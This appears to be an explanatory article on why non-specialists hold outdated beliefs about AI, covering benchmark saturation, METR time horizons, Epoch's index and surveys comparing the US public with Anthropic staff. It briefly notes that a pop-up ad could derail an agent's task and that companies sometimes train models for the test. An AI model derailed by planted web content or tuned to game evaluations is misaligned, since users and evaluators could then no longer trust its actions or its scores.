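# Why non-specialists hold outdated beliefs about AI capabilities, and how this affects their plans

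## What makes a belief about AI outdated

A belief about artificial intelligence (AI) is outdated when it once fitted the evidence but later changes have made it wrong. This does not depend on how long someone has held the belief, because old beliefs can still be correct and newly learned ones can already be outdated. AI changes fast enough that a statement about it can be true when someone learns it and false by the time they act on it. This matters most to people who plan around AI without working on it, such as a head teacher setting an exam policy or an official drafting a rule.

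These planners are non-specialists, meaning people whose work or plans AI affects but who do not build, test or study AI systems. The term applies regardless of education, so a cardiologist, a professor of combinatorics or the manager of a software company can be a non-specialist, as can a teacher who plans lessons with a chatbot every evening. Expertise in another field helps someone judge whether an answer in that field is right, but not which AI system produced it or whether a better system came out last month.

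### Models, products and tests

A model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. People mostly use models through products. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the science that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, gives the example of ChatGPT, which combines several models of different sizes and abilities with a chat window, web access and other parts. Someone who says they tried ChatGPT therefore hasn't specified which model answered.

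A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, so the models that qualify change over time. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro as examples of language systems. By November, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon were at the top of one independent ranking.

Which model a person gets depends on their access tier, which may be free, paid or restricted. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the most expensive ChatGPT plans received it immediately and the cheaper paid plans had to wait, according to Pixel Magazine's *OpenAI liga o GPT-6 Astra aos planos topo, mas corta nas mensagens* (2026). Subscribers at $200 a month could send 200 messages a week to the strongest version, and subscribers at $100 could send 50. Even for the ordinary version, each plan allowed about half as many messages as for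 the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so a paying customer could easily spend much of the day with the older model. Parvez (2026) wrote an article on where in ChatGPT users would find the new model, *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you*. People on free plans see even less. Emily DeJeu, who teaches the use of AI in business at Carnegie Mellon University, called it "misguided" to judge AI's capabilities from free services alone, in a CNN story that the local broadcaster KVIA carried.

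An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. A chatbot can explain how to fix a spreadsheet, while an agent can open the file, fix it and save it. Experience with one is a poor guide to the other. Agents can do more, but an early mistake can spoil the steps that follow. Bengio and colleagues noted that at the end of 2025 a pop-up advertisement on a website could still derail a whole task.

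Benchmarks, the fixed sets of test tasks used to compare models, also go out of date. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, used to separate strong models from weak ones. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, dropped it from its overall index because of saturation, meaning that models scored too high for the test to distinguish between them. Scores also change when the index does. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 in the firm's *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from early September, but about 57 by mid-November, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), because the firm had made the index harder, so a remembered score means little without its date and index version.

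### Capability and adoption

Capability is what an AI system can do when someone uses it well, whether or not anyone does. Adoption is how widely and deeply people and organisations use it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products and deciding to adopt them. They argue that each has its own speed limit and that the large economic effects will take decades. People dispute that last prediction, but the distinction does not depend on it.

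According to figures collected by Bengio and colleagues, programmers took up AI coding assistants within one to four years of release. Medical systems that match human diagnosis in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and the training of doctors. A doctor who sees no diagnostic AI on the ward therefore has good evidence about how widely it is used, but almost none about what it can do. Someone who watches an impressive demonstration can just as easily make the opposite mistake and assume that jobs involving similar work have already changed.

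### Four kinds of belief

Beliefs about what AI can do now become outdated fastest, because a single release can overturn them. Eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra was released, its successor scored five points higher on Artificial Analysis' index at a 20% lower price. A manager who had rejected Astra as not quite good enough or too expensive then had reason to reconsider.

Beliefs about how fast AI is improving go out of date more slowly, since it takes several releases to show that a trend has changed. But people can know the pace and still picture the system they last used. Suppose someone accepts the estimate, current at the end of 2025, that the length of programming task an agent can manage doubles about every seven months. If they last tried an agent 21 months ago, that length has doubled three times on this trend, so agents can now manage tasks eight times as long. Few people adjust their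 memories this way.

A belief about what AI will do by a given date depends on assumptions about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. The belief becomes outdated when either assumption does, which can happen years before the date arrives. Bengio and colleagues wrote that, if the trend held, AI systems could complete hours-long software projects on their own by 2027 or 2028 and days-long ones by the end of the decade. Someone who planned around those years has to check before 2027 whether the pace of improvement has changed.

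Some beliefs about how widely people use AI become outdated faster than others, because access can spread within a year while working habits take much longer to change. Deloitte's *AI adoption to AI adaptation* reports that workers' access to AI tools grew by 50% in one year, yet fewer than 60% of those with access use them in their daily work, and 84% of organisations have not redesigned jobs or workflows around AI. (Deloitte is a consultancy and has an interest in finding that companies need redesigning.) Bengio and colleagues put the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more. The forum post *The 99th percentile illusion in AI* cites Microsoft's estimate that 16.3% of the world's population, or roughly 1.3 billion people, used generative AI in 2025. Both figures can be right because they measure different things, so a school or a ministry can make a mistake even with an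 up-to-date figure if it picks the wrong one for its purpose.

### Age and error

Belief age is the age of the evidence behind a belief, regardless of when a person read about it. If a teacher learned this morning about a test from spring 2025, the resulting belief may feel new, but it is more than a year and a half old.

An old belief about AI can still be right. People have complained for years that chatbots make things up, and Bengio and colleagues, using evidence from before December 2025, reported that AI could not reliably produce text free of false statements. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis measured how often OpenAI's newest models guess when they lack the answer to a factual question. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed 59% of the time and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol 55%. These rates cover only the questions a model lacks the answer to, and Astra came second among all models on the accuracy part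 of the same test. The old complaint is therefore still right in a narrower form, which is that these models tend to guess when they lack an answer.

But a newly formed belief can be wrong from the start. The same list from February 2026 included maths and science problems that require "novel insight". On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946: given a number of points in a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the proof took a straightforward query to a chatbot, and mathematics' top journal would probably have published it if humans alone had produced it. The proof shows that "cannot" was no longer true, though not that models can do this on demand. Anyone who opened the review in June, saw that a hundred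 experts had written it four months earlier, and accepted that line formed a new belief that was already wrong.

The word "still" in a headline deserves some suspicion for the same reason. TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* draws on the February review, so its claim covers evidence only up to November 2025. Someone who reads it a year later would need newer evidence to know whether the claim is still true.

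A belief that AI has overcome a weakness can also become outdated. Late in November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, a weakness he had thought was gone (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). That is one experienced user's judgement, but Artificial Analysis measured a decline in the sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about software because it more often left out key facts. A belief's age is a reason to check it, but does not show whether models have since improved or worsened.

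### Errors in both directions

A familiar mistake is to underrate what has improved. Someone sees a model fail at something simple, finds it funny, and still remembers the failure after newer models have replaced that one. The forum post *The bias still making some experts underestimate LLMs* (LLMs are large language models, the kind behind chatbots) compares an older model's answer with a later one's. The older model gave an answer implying that 5 − 1 = 2, then rated it a near-miss. The later model's answer was so adequate that the writer found it too boring to recommend. This is probably part of the problem, since people rarely share screenshots of boring correct answers. As the title suggests, experts can make this mistake too.

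Others overrate AI because they believe what someone promised. OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as the most intelligent model in its range, but LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that independent testers found no major advance overall. The model was better at programming and made things up less often, but it only matched its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' general index, at two and a half times the price per unit of text. A buyer who took the new version number as proof of a general leap would have been wrong about the product despite following the news.

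Hearing mostly about AI's successes also leads people to overrate it. *The 99th percentile illusion in AI* argues that the public image of AI comes from its best results under favourable conditions, which few people see for themselves. This seems plausible because about half of American adults do not use chatbots at all, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell acknowledges AI's gold medals in mathematics and its help with long-standing scientific problems, but objects to the story that true artificial intelligence has arrived and will change everything.

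One person can easily underrate AI at mathematics and also trust it too much on facts. Bengio and colleagues likewise warn policymakers against both missing capabilities that emerge quickly and overreacting to technical advances that may never become practical.

### One belief, from early 2025 to late 2026

The following case is an illustration. The manager is invented, but the products, tests and publications around her are real.

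In February 2025, the manager of a small charity asks a free chatbot to turn thirty project reports into one summary for a funder. The summary reads well, but it leaves out a project and includes two figures that appear in none of the reports. She tries twice more, gets similar results, and concludes that AI cannot do this task reliably. That is a fair conclusion about that product in that month, though it rests on only three attempts. To recheck it later, she would need a record of the model, the tier, her exact request, the number of errors and what she meant by "reliably", but she keeps no record and remembers only the conclusion.

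By December 2025 the belief is ten months old. Models that work through intermediate steps before they answer have become common, and agents have improved, chiefly at programming. These gains may not carry over to her summarizing task, because a computer can run code to see whether it works, but someone has to read a summary to check it. She would now have to recheck the way she ran the trial. Pasting thirty reports into a chat window may no longer make sense if an agent can open the files itself.

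In February 2026 she finds Bengio and colleagues' list and feels vindicated, because false statements are among the problems on it. She should check the date of the evidence, which stops before December, and the standard the experts applied. They denied that AI could avoid false statements "with very high reliability". She proofreads everything before it goes to a funder, so she may not need reliability close to that.

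GPT-6 Astra comes out in September, and her charity has the Business Standard plan. A colleague tries "the new one" and finds it no better. She first needs to find out which model the colleague used, because that plan did not get Astra on the first day and, according to Pixel Magazine, allowed only 15 messages a month to the strongest versions. If it was Astra, the colleague may be right, because the independent tests showed gains mainly in programming.

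Two months later OpenAI offers GPT-6.2 Sol as its model for everyday work (OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Testers have just measured weaknesses in it that resemble both of her original complaints, the invented figures and the missing project, but they measured them on other tasks. A model that guesses when it can't answer a quiz question may do much better when the right figure is in the documents in front of it, and no benchmark can show whether that holds for her thirty reports. She has to run them again, several times, and count both the invented figures and the omissions. She should also time the checking, because a draft with one wrong number in it might still take her less time than writing the summary herself. She didn't measure that in February 2025.

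## How fast AI capabilities change and how the change is measured

If the charity manager runs her thirty reports again, she learns how AI now does on those reports. Measuring how fast AI improves in general takes many tasks, many models and several years, plus a scale that fits all of them. The best-known scale is the time horizon, introduced in March 2025 by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%.

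### How METR works out a time horizon

METR begins with a set of tasks, mostly from software work. The easiest are simple ones such as looking up a fact, and the longest take a person up to 30 hours. Every task has written instructions and a program that marks the result as a success or a failure.

METR then times software engineers on the tasks. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), who reanalysed the data on 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, METR typically collects about four attempts per task, drops the failed ones and takes the geometric mean of the rest, a kind of average that one very slow engineer can't distort much. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timing, for example because too few engineers succeeded, so it used an expert's figure instead.

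Next, each model attempts the same tasks several times without help. METR now has a long list of successes and failures, each next to the human time for that task, and it fits a curve to them:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, p is the model's chance of success, α is higher for more capable models, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p equals 0.5. The 80% horizon is always shorter because it requires a higher chance of success.

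For example, METR's figures for GPT-5, released in August 2025, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as the forum user tdo (2025) reported at the time in *tdko's Shortform*. These two points determine the curve, and the last two rows below are calculated from it.

| Chance of success | Length of task for GPT-5, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
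| 90% | about 9 minutes |
| 99% | about 30 seconds |

The 99% row is only a rough guide, since real results don't follow such a simple curve closely, but it shows roughly how much a horizon depends on the reliability required. On the same curve, GPT-5 would succeed at about two in three one-hour tasks and about one in four eight-hour tasks.

METR ignores how long the model takes, so people are wrong to read a two-hour horizon as two hours of work by the model. The 50% success rate mostly means that the model can do about half the tasks of that length and can't do the others, though people also misread it as the chance of success on every attempt. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model tried the same task repeatedly, 83% of the sets of runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Sending an identical request again after a failure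 is therefore unlikely to help.

### From seven months to less than four

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take people. It found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That figure is now out of date. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used tasks that take people far longer than the old ones. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information.

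The two doubling times lead to very different horizons within a year or two. Doubling every seven months makes the horizon 3.3 times as long after a year, while doubling every 3.6 months makes it ten times as long. To be up to date, the person who last tried an agent 21 months ago would have to imagine tasks eight times as long at the old seven-month pace, but more than fifty times as long if the new pace had held throughout.

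The faster figure fits the older measurements reasonably well. The time horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 to roughly 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is a little over four doublings in thirteen months, or about one every three months. METR changed the tasks in between, so this is only a rough check.

A third doubling time, four months, appears in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. The summary gives that figure for the original chart, but it probably describes the newer models that METR kept adding after the 2025 paper. All three figures are cited for what looks like the same chart, and readers can distinguish them only by date.

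The pace of AI progress may be changing again. METR spent part of the autumn inside Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, to find out whether AI is speeding up AI research there. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's central estimate was that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

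### How uncertain the horizons are

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in early 2026 with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, points out that the 95% error range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, which is about thirteen months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. It was therefore hard to distinguish Opus 4.6 from a model half a year older or newer using this measurement. Round figures such as "a work week" should be read with the same caution.

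The range is so wide because METR had been running out of hard tasks. When a model solves nearly everything, there are too few failures to show where its success drops to 50%. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, had already shown this problem. METR estimated its horizon at 4 hours 50 minutes, the example in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), with an upper end 4.4 times as high, or about 21 hours. METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks in January, which cut that factor to 2.3. Even then, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

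Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. Four attempts at a task that takes a work week use about 160 hours of skilled labour before any model has tried it, and some of the engineers will fail. METR says on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may skip some releases for lack of capacity, so someone who looks up the newest model may find no figure for it.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis from 29 November, asked how much it matters that the human times are themselves uncertain. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable:

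- Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the error ranges by 14%.
- Counting the failed human attempts, which METR drops, raised the horizons by 28–47%.
- A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one engineer and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The trend can be reliable even if the individual estimates are not. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, the horizons are too short by that factor too, but their doubling time stays the same. The trend would be distorted only if the error grew with task length. That could have happened if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest engineers, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check.

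METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and let the data determine the curve's shape. They found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly harder for the models than shorter ones. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on the chart.

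They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and outside the flat stretch METR's assumption held up fairly well, but it might fail again for tasks longer than 30 hours. If there is another flat stretch in that range, horizons could rise sharply while the models improve only a little. A steep stretch would have the opposite effect. So the chart is good evidence that AI is improving fast at this kind of work, but a horizon ten times as long doesn't mean the model is ten times as capable.

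### Tasks that a program cannot mark

Everything so far concerns verifiable tasks, where a program can check the result. AI companies have made much of their recent progress on these tasks through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it when it gets something right. This works well for code and mathematics, but it is much harder to do when nobody can quickly tell whether the result was good, as when choosing a research direction.

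METR's November update included some tasks of that kind, and Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff scored the designs and found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

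Two tasks are a small sample, and designing AI tests is an unusual job, but much of what non-specialists want from AI is closer to grading an argument than to fixing a program. Teachers mark essays and officials weigh objections to draft rules, and no program can check whether they got it right. There is also some evidence that the recent speed-up has been narrower than it appears from the headline numbers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, looked for acceleration in several measures and found it in three, concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose results are harder to check.

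### Benchmarks that wear out, and an index that joins them

Ordinary benchmarks are easier to interpret than time horizons, because a score is the share of questions a model gets right. But a benchmark stops being useful for tracking progress once models answer nearly every question correctly, which can happen within a year. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. At the start of 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September OpenAI announced a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra.

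| Model | Date | FrontierMath Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | early 2026 | below 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | by June 2026 | about 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 98% |

In about nine months, the Tier 4 mathematics benchmark went from nearly impossible for AI models to too easy to measure much further progress. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks usually take one to three years to saturate. The best Tier 4 score is now 98%, so it can rise by at most two percentage points. Someone who sees that nearly flat line next year might conclude that AI progress in mathematics has stalled.

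Epoch AI's Capabilities Index puts models on one scale even if they never took the same test. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve that links a model's general capability to its expected score. Epoch AI explains that these curves can connect an old, easy benchmark to a new, hard one because many models have taken several of the same tests. Unlike a measurement in hours, a point on this scale has no concrete meaning until someone converts it into expected scores on particular tests.

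Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason step by step before they answer. Models without that kind of reasoning gained 6 points a year. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 161 in June 2026, ProPakistani reported. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on 9 November, according to Epoch's newsletter of 11 November. That is a gain of 13 points in five months, nearly a year's worth at the trend rate.

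Part of that jump may come from the scale, because scores on this index can also change while the model stays the same. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164 when comparing it with the new GPT-6 Astra. In late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, listed it at 166. An overall score also hides differences between fields. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra led overall with 166 and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. A manager who picks the top model on the index for a team of programmers could therefore get one that is weaker at software engineering.

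### How many releases a yearly check misses

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. By late October, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and Google had released Gemini 4 Argon, both at or near the top of Epoch's index. At the end of October, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users only. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and then Gemini 4 Neon came out in November. The Neon release led Artificial Analysis to remark that Google "continues to accelerate its release cadence".

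Three companies released seven frontier models in autumn 2026, not counting cheaper versions such as GPT-6.2 Sol or the new Chinese models. That rate would mean 28 a year, though the rest of 2026 may have been slower. Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Fable 5, Fable 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also came out in the past twelve months, so someone who last looked in early December 2025 has missed at least fourteen frontier models.

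Far fewer releases set a new record. After o1-mini set one on Epoch's index in September 2024, only three models set new records over the next seven months (o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3), or about five a year. A new model can also be worse than its rivals at the task a buyer needs it for. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested the November models on 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but they called it bad at software engineering. Missing one release often matters little, but after a year of missed releases, a person's picture of AI is several records out of date and the time horizon may have grown tenfold.

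### Ordinary office work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people often share METR's chart as a sign that AI will soon replace a large proportion of office workers. METR was more careful in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its plain-language summary of the original paper, where it wrote that the link between its measurements and real-world impact was unclear. Models at the time could not reliably do even the work of a remote assistant.

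Outside software, the time a task takes a human can be a poor measure of how difficult it is for a model. Nguyen and Fithian cite two attempts to apply this measure to other work. METR found that human time was only weakly related to whether a model succeeded at tasks about understanding videos. Another group got a similar result for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A horizon of one work week in software therefore doesn't mean that a model can do a week of bookkeeping.

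Epoch tested models more directly by giving them its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with 65% of the available points on average. The researchers suggest some reasons why benchmark scores look so much better. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train their models for the test. Benchmark designers also often set the difficulty according to what earlier models could do, so a high score may only show that a model beats its predecessors.

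In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index, met the standard for an employee. The tasks came from one research institute, and a model that falls short of a good employee may still save that employee a lot of time. A score of 65% doesn't show how long it would take to fix the model's work.

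AI companies have also begun to publish data from their own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such data from OpenAI and Google with time horizons that others had extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found for the same models in its daily work, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours of human work. Naam puts that at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

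The 26.7-hour estimate is an extrapolation from scores on Epoch's index, not a METR measurement, so the comparison reflects worse on such extrapolations than on METR. Some critics have also objected that the companies' data may include impossible tasks, which would lower the office figures. It would take many impossible tasks to explain a gap that large, but neither number measures how often a model would get a charity's or school's own paperwork right.

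## What the public thinks AI can do

Three companies together released a frontier model about every two weeks in autumn 2026, and most people had other things to follow, so the public's beliefs about AI may be out of date. A poll on whether people like AI can't show whether they are. Pollsters have to ask people what they think AI can do, ask the same questions of a group that sees more of the technology, and compare the answers with AI systems' test results. Anthropic asked the public and its own staff such questions in August 2026.

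### The public and Anthropic's staff

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared when 10,980 US adults and 1,334 people who work at Anthropic expected AI to be able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. According to Park (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the research, the question covered only what would be technically possible, whether or not companies used AI that way.

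Park writes that the two groups had similar views of what AI can do now. IT之家's *Anthropic内部调查* (2026), a Chinese news item that draws on Business Insider, describes the result the same way. The groups disagreed about the future and about how much time AI saves.

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
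| Think that AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% | over half |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% | 59% |
| Growth of the US economy in 2030 that the median person's answers imply | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The two rows on people's own work leave out US adults without a job, and the row on time saved covers only US adults who use AI at work. Sacher and colleagues calculated the growth figures in the last row by putting each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, rather than asking people to guess the figures.

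The public's expectations look fairly bold, so if people are behind, it isn't because they expect AI to stay as it is. Nearly four in ten expect a Nobel-level discovery within about four years, and even the public's 5.4% growth figure is more than double the 2.2% by which the US economy grew last year.

### Agreement about the present

The similar answers about today's AI don't show that ordinary people know about as much as insiders do. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of each group had said that AI can already draft a contract as well as a good lawyer. The two groups' answers would match, but 40% of each group would be wrong if AI can do it, and 60% if it can't.

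Anthropic's staff are also an imperfect standard, because people from every department answered, not only AI researchers. They know how AI performs on the work Anthropic does, but a recruiter there may know no more than a teacher about whether AI can identify a rash.

Test results only partly settle whether the public is right about what AI can do. There is no single right way to write an everyday email, so a program can't easily mark one. For scientific discovery, the nearest evidence is probably the OpenAI model's disproof of the Erdős conjecture, but there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and in other fields the prize often comes decades after the discovery. People may also disagree about what counts as a discovery by AI. Two of the winners of the 2024 chemistry prize had developed AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, so someone who includes discoveries made with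 AI's help could say that AI has already made a Nobel-winning discovery. Someone who counts only discoveries AI makes alone could give the opposite answer while believing the same things about AI.

### Different jobs, different answers

The gap on respondents' own jobs is the most striking in the survey but also the hardest to interpret. A plumber and a programmer with the same beliefs about AI could give very different answers and both be right. The plumber might say that AI could do a tenth of the job, mainly quotes and invoices, while the programmer might say four-fifths. The survey answers follow this pattern. IT之家 reports that people in skilled trades, production and transport expected AI to take over the smallest share of their work, while people in technology, business and finance expected more.

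Jobs at Anthropic are unusual even for a technology company. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Someone who works like that can answer 75% without being especially optimistic.

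People who already use AI also give high estimates. Anthropic began surveying users of its Claude models in April 2026, and The Decoder reported that half of respondents said AI could already handle half their work, well above the 28% that US workers on average expect by 2030. But people who choose to use Claude presumably have work that suits it, so they aren't representative of workers in general.

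It would be fairer to compare programmers at Anthropic with programmers elsewhere, or to ask everyone about the same job. The Nobel question comes close to the second option, because everyone judged the same achievement. The gap was still 52 percentage points, which differences between jobs can't directly explain.

Experience may explain part of the difference. Staff have larger budgets for AI tools and often try models before release, so they may be judging a stronger product than the public can buy. Among people who use AI at work, staff were more than twice as likely as the public to say that it cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less. These answers describe what people have already experienced, so the two groups differ about the present in this respect, even if they agree on which tasks AI can do. According to Park, beliefs about time saved also contributed most to the gap in implied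 growth.

Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, estimates that the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI. If so, the staff's answers may indicate what other workers will say in 2028. That seems reasonable for other software companies, but much less so for hospitals or building sites.

### Who answered, and who was left out

Morning Consult surveyed the public through an online panel that people choose to join. It adjusted the results to match the US population on age, education, income and other characteristics, but they still leave out adults who don't use the internet. Those adults probably have less experience of AI than most, so the public may know less about it than the survey suggests. Sacher and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may still differ from the population after the adjustment.

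Members of the public could also answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. Sacher and colleagues excluded those answers when they calculated the percentages. Including them would lower the share who expect a Nobel-level discovery from 39% to between 31% and 34%. The exclusion matters for a study of outdated beliefs because people who say they don't know don't hold an outdated belief. Staff had no "don't know" option, but they could skip a question.

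The staff have a stake in AI's success because their employer benefits from it, and people who expect fast progress are more likely to apply for a job there. Yet most of them also expected US unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030, a forecast that hardly promotes AI. Their optimism about the technology may well be sincere, but it could still be too high. The 91% is good evidence of what people at one AI company expect, but only a forecasting record can show whether such expectations tend to come true. The LEAP panel is building such a record with experts and members of the public.

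### Ratings for particular kinds of work

Nine months before that survey, Anthropic asked a much larger sample about AI at work. *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) reports on an online survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, which the polling firm YouGov ran in November and December 2025. Respondents rated how well an AI tool could perform each of 14 workplace tasks "today". Research got the highest rating, with 75% saying AI was at least as good as humans, and service and support got the lowest, with 44%.

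By the closest available tests, many of the 75% overrated AI's ability to do research. If the public simply lagged behind, they would have underrated it. In November 2026, no model did Epoch AI's own work to the standard of an employee, and METR's staff found none of the models' test designs useful. These models were much newer than any the respondents could have tried in 2025.

But "research" can mean anything from finding out which boiler to buy to designing a study, and a chatbot with web access may well do the first faster than a human. The question also didn't specify which humans to compare AI with, whereas the comparison in the August 2026 survey was with a skilled professional.

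The scoring probably pushed the percentages up. Respondents chose from a five-point scale, and Anthropic counted the top three points as "as good or better", including the middle point, which some people pick when they are unsure. But Anthropic kept the "don't know" answers in the total this time, which pulls the percentages down. Because of that change alone, differences between the two surveys' figures can't be treated as changes in opinion.

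The low rating for service and support may reflect the particular products people have used. Most people encounter AI in customer service through whatever their bank or airline has installed, which can be old or tightly restricted. They may be judging that product fairly and then assuming that AI in general is no better. The survey can't confirm this explanation, but if it is right, the respondents have mistaken slow adoption for weak capability.

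Reluctance to use AI also doesn't show that people think it is weak. Across the 14 tasks, respondents were more willing to use AI where they rated it as more capable. But even for research and data analysis, which they rated among AI's strongest tasks, nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work. A manager whose team refuses to use a new tool therefore can't infer that the team underrates it, because they may think it works and still not want it.

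### What people have in mind when they hear "AI"

Americans hear more about AI than they used to. According to Pew Research Center, the share of adults who had heard or read "a lot" about it rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025, and was 48% in February 2026. Pew dropped a short introduction to the question in 2026, which makes the last comparison a little less certain. The share who had heard a lot about chatbots rose faster, from 28% in August 2024 to 44% in February 2026.

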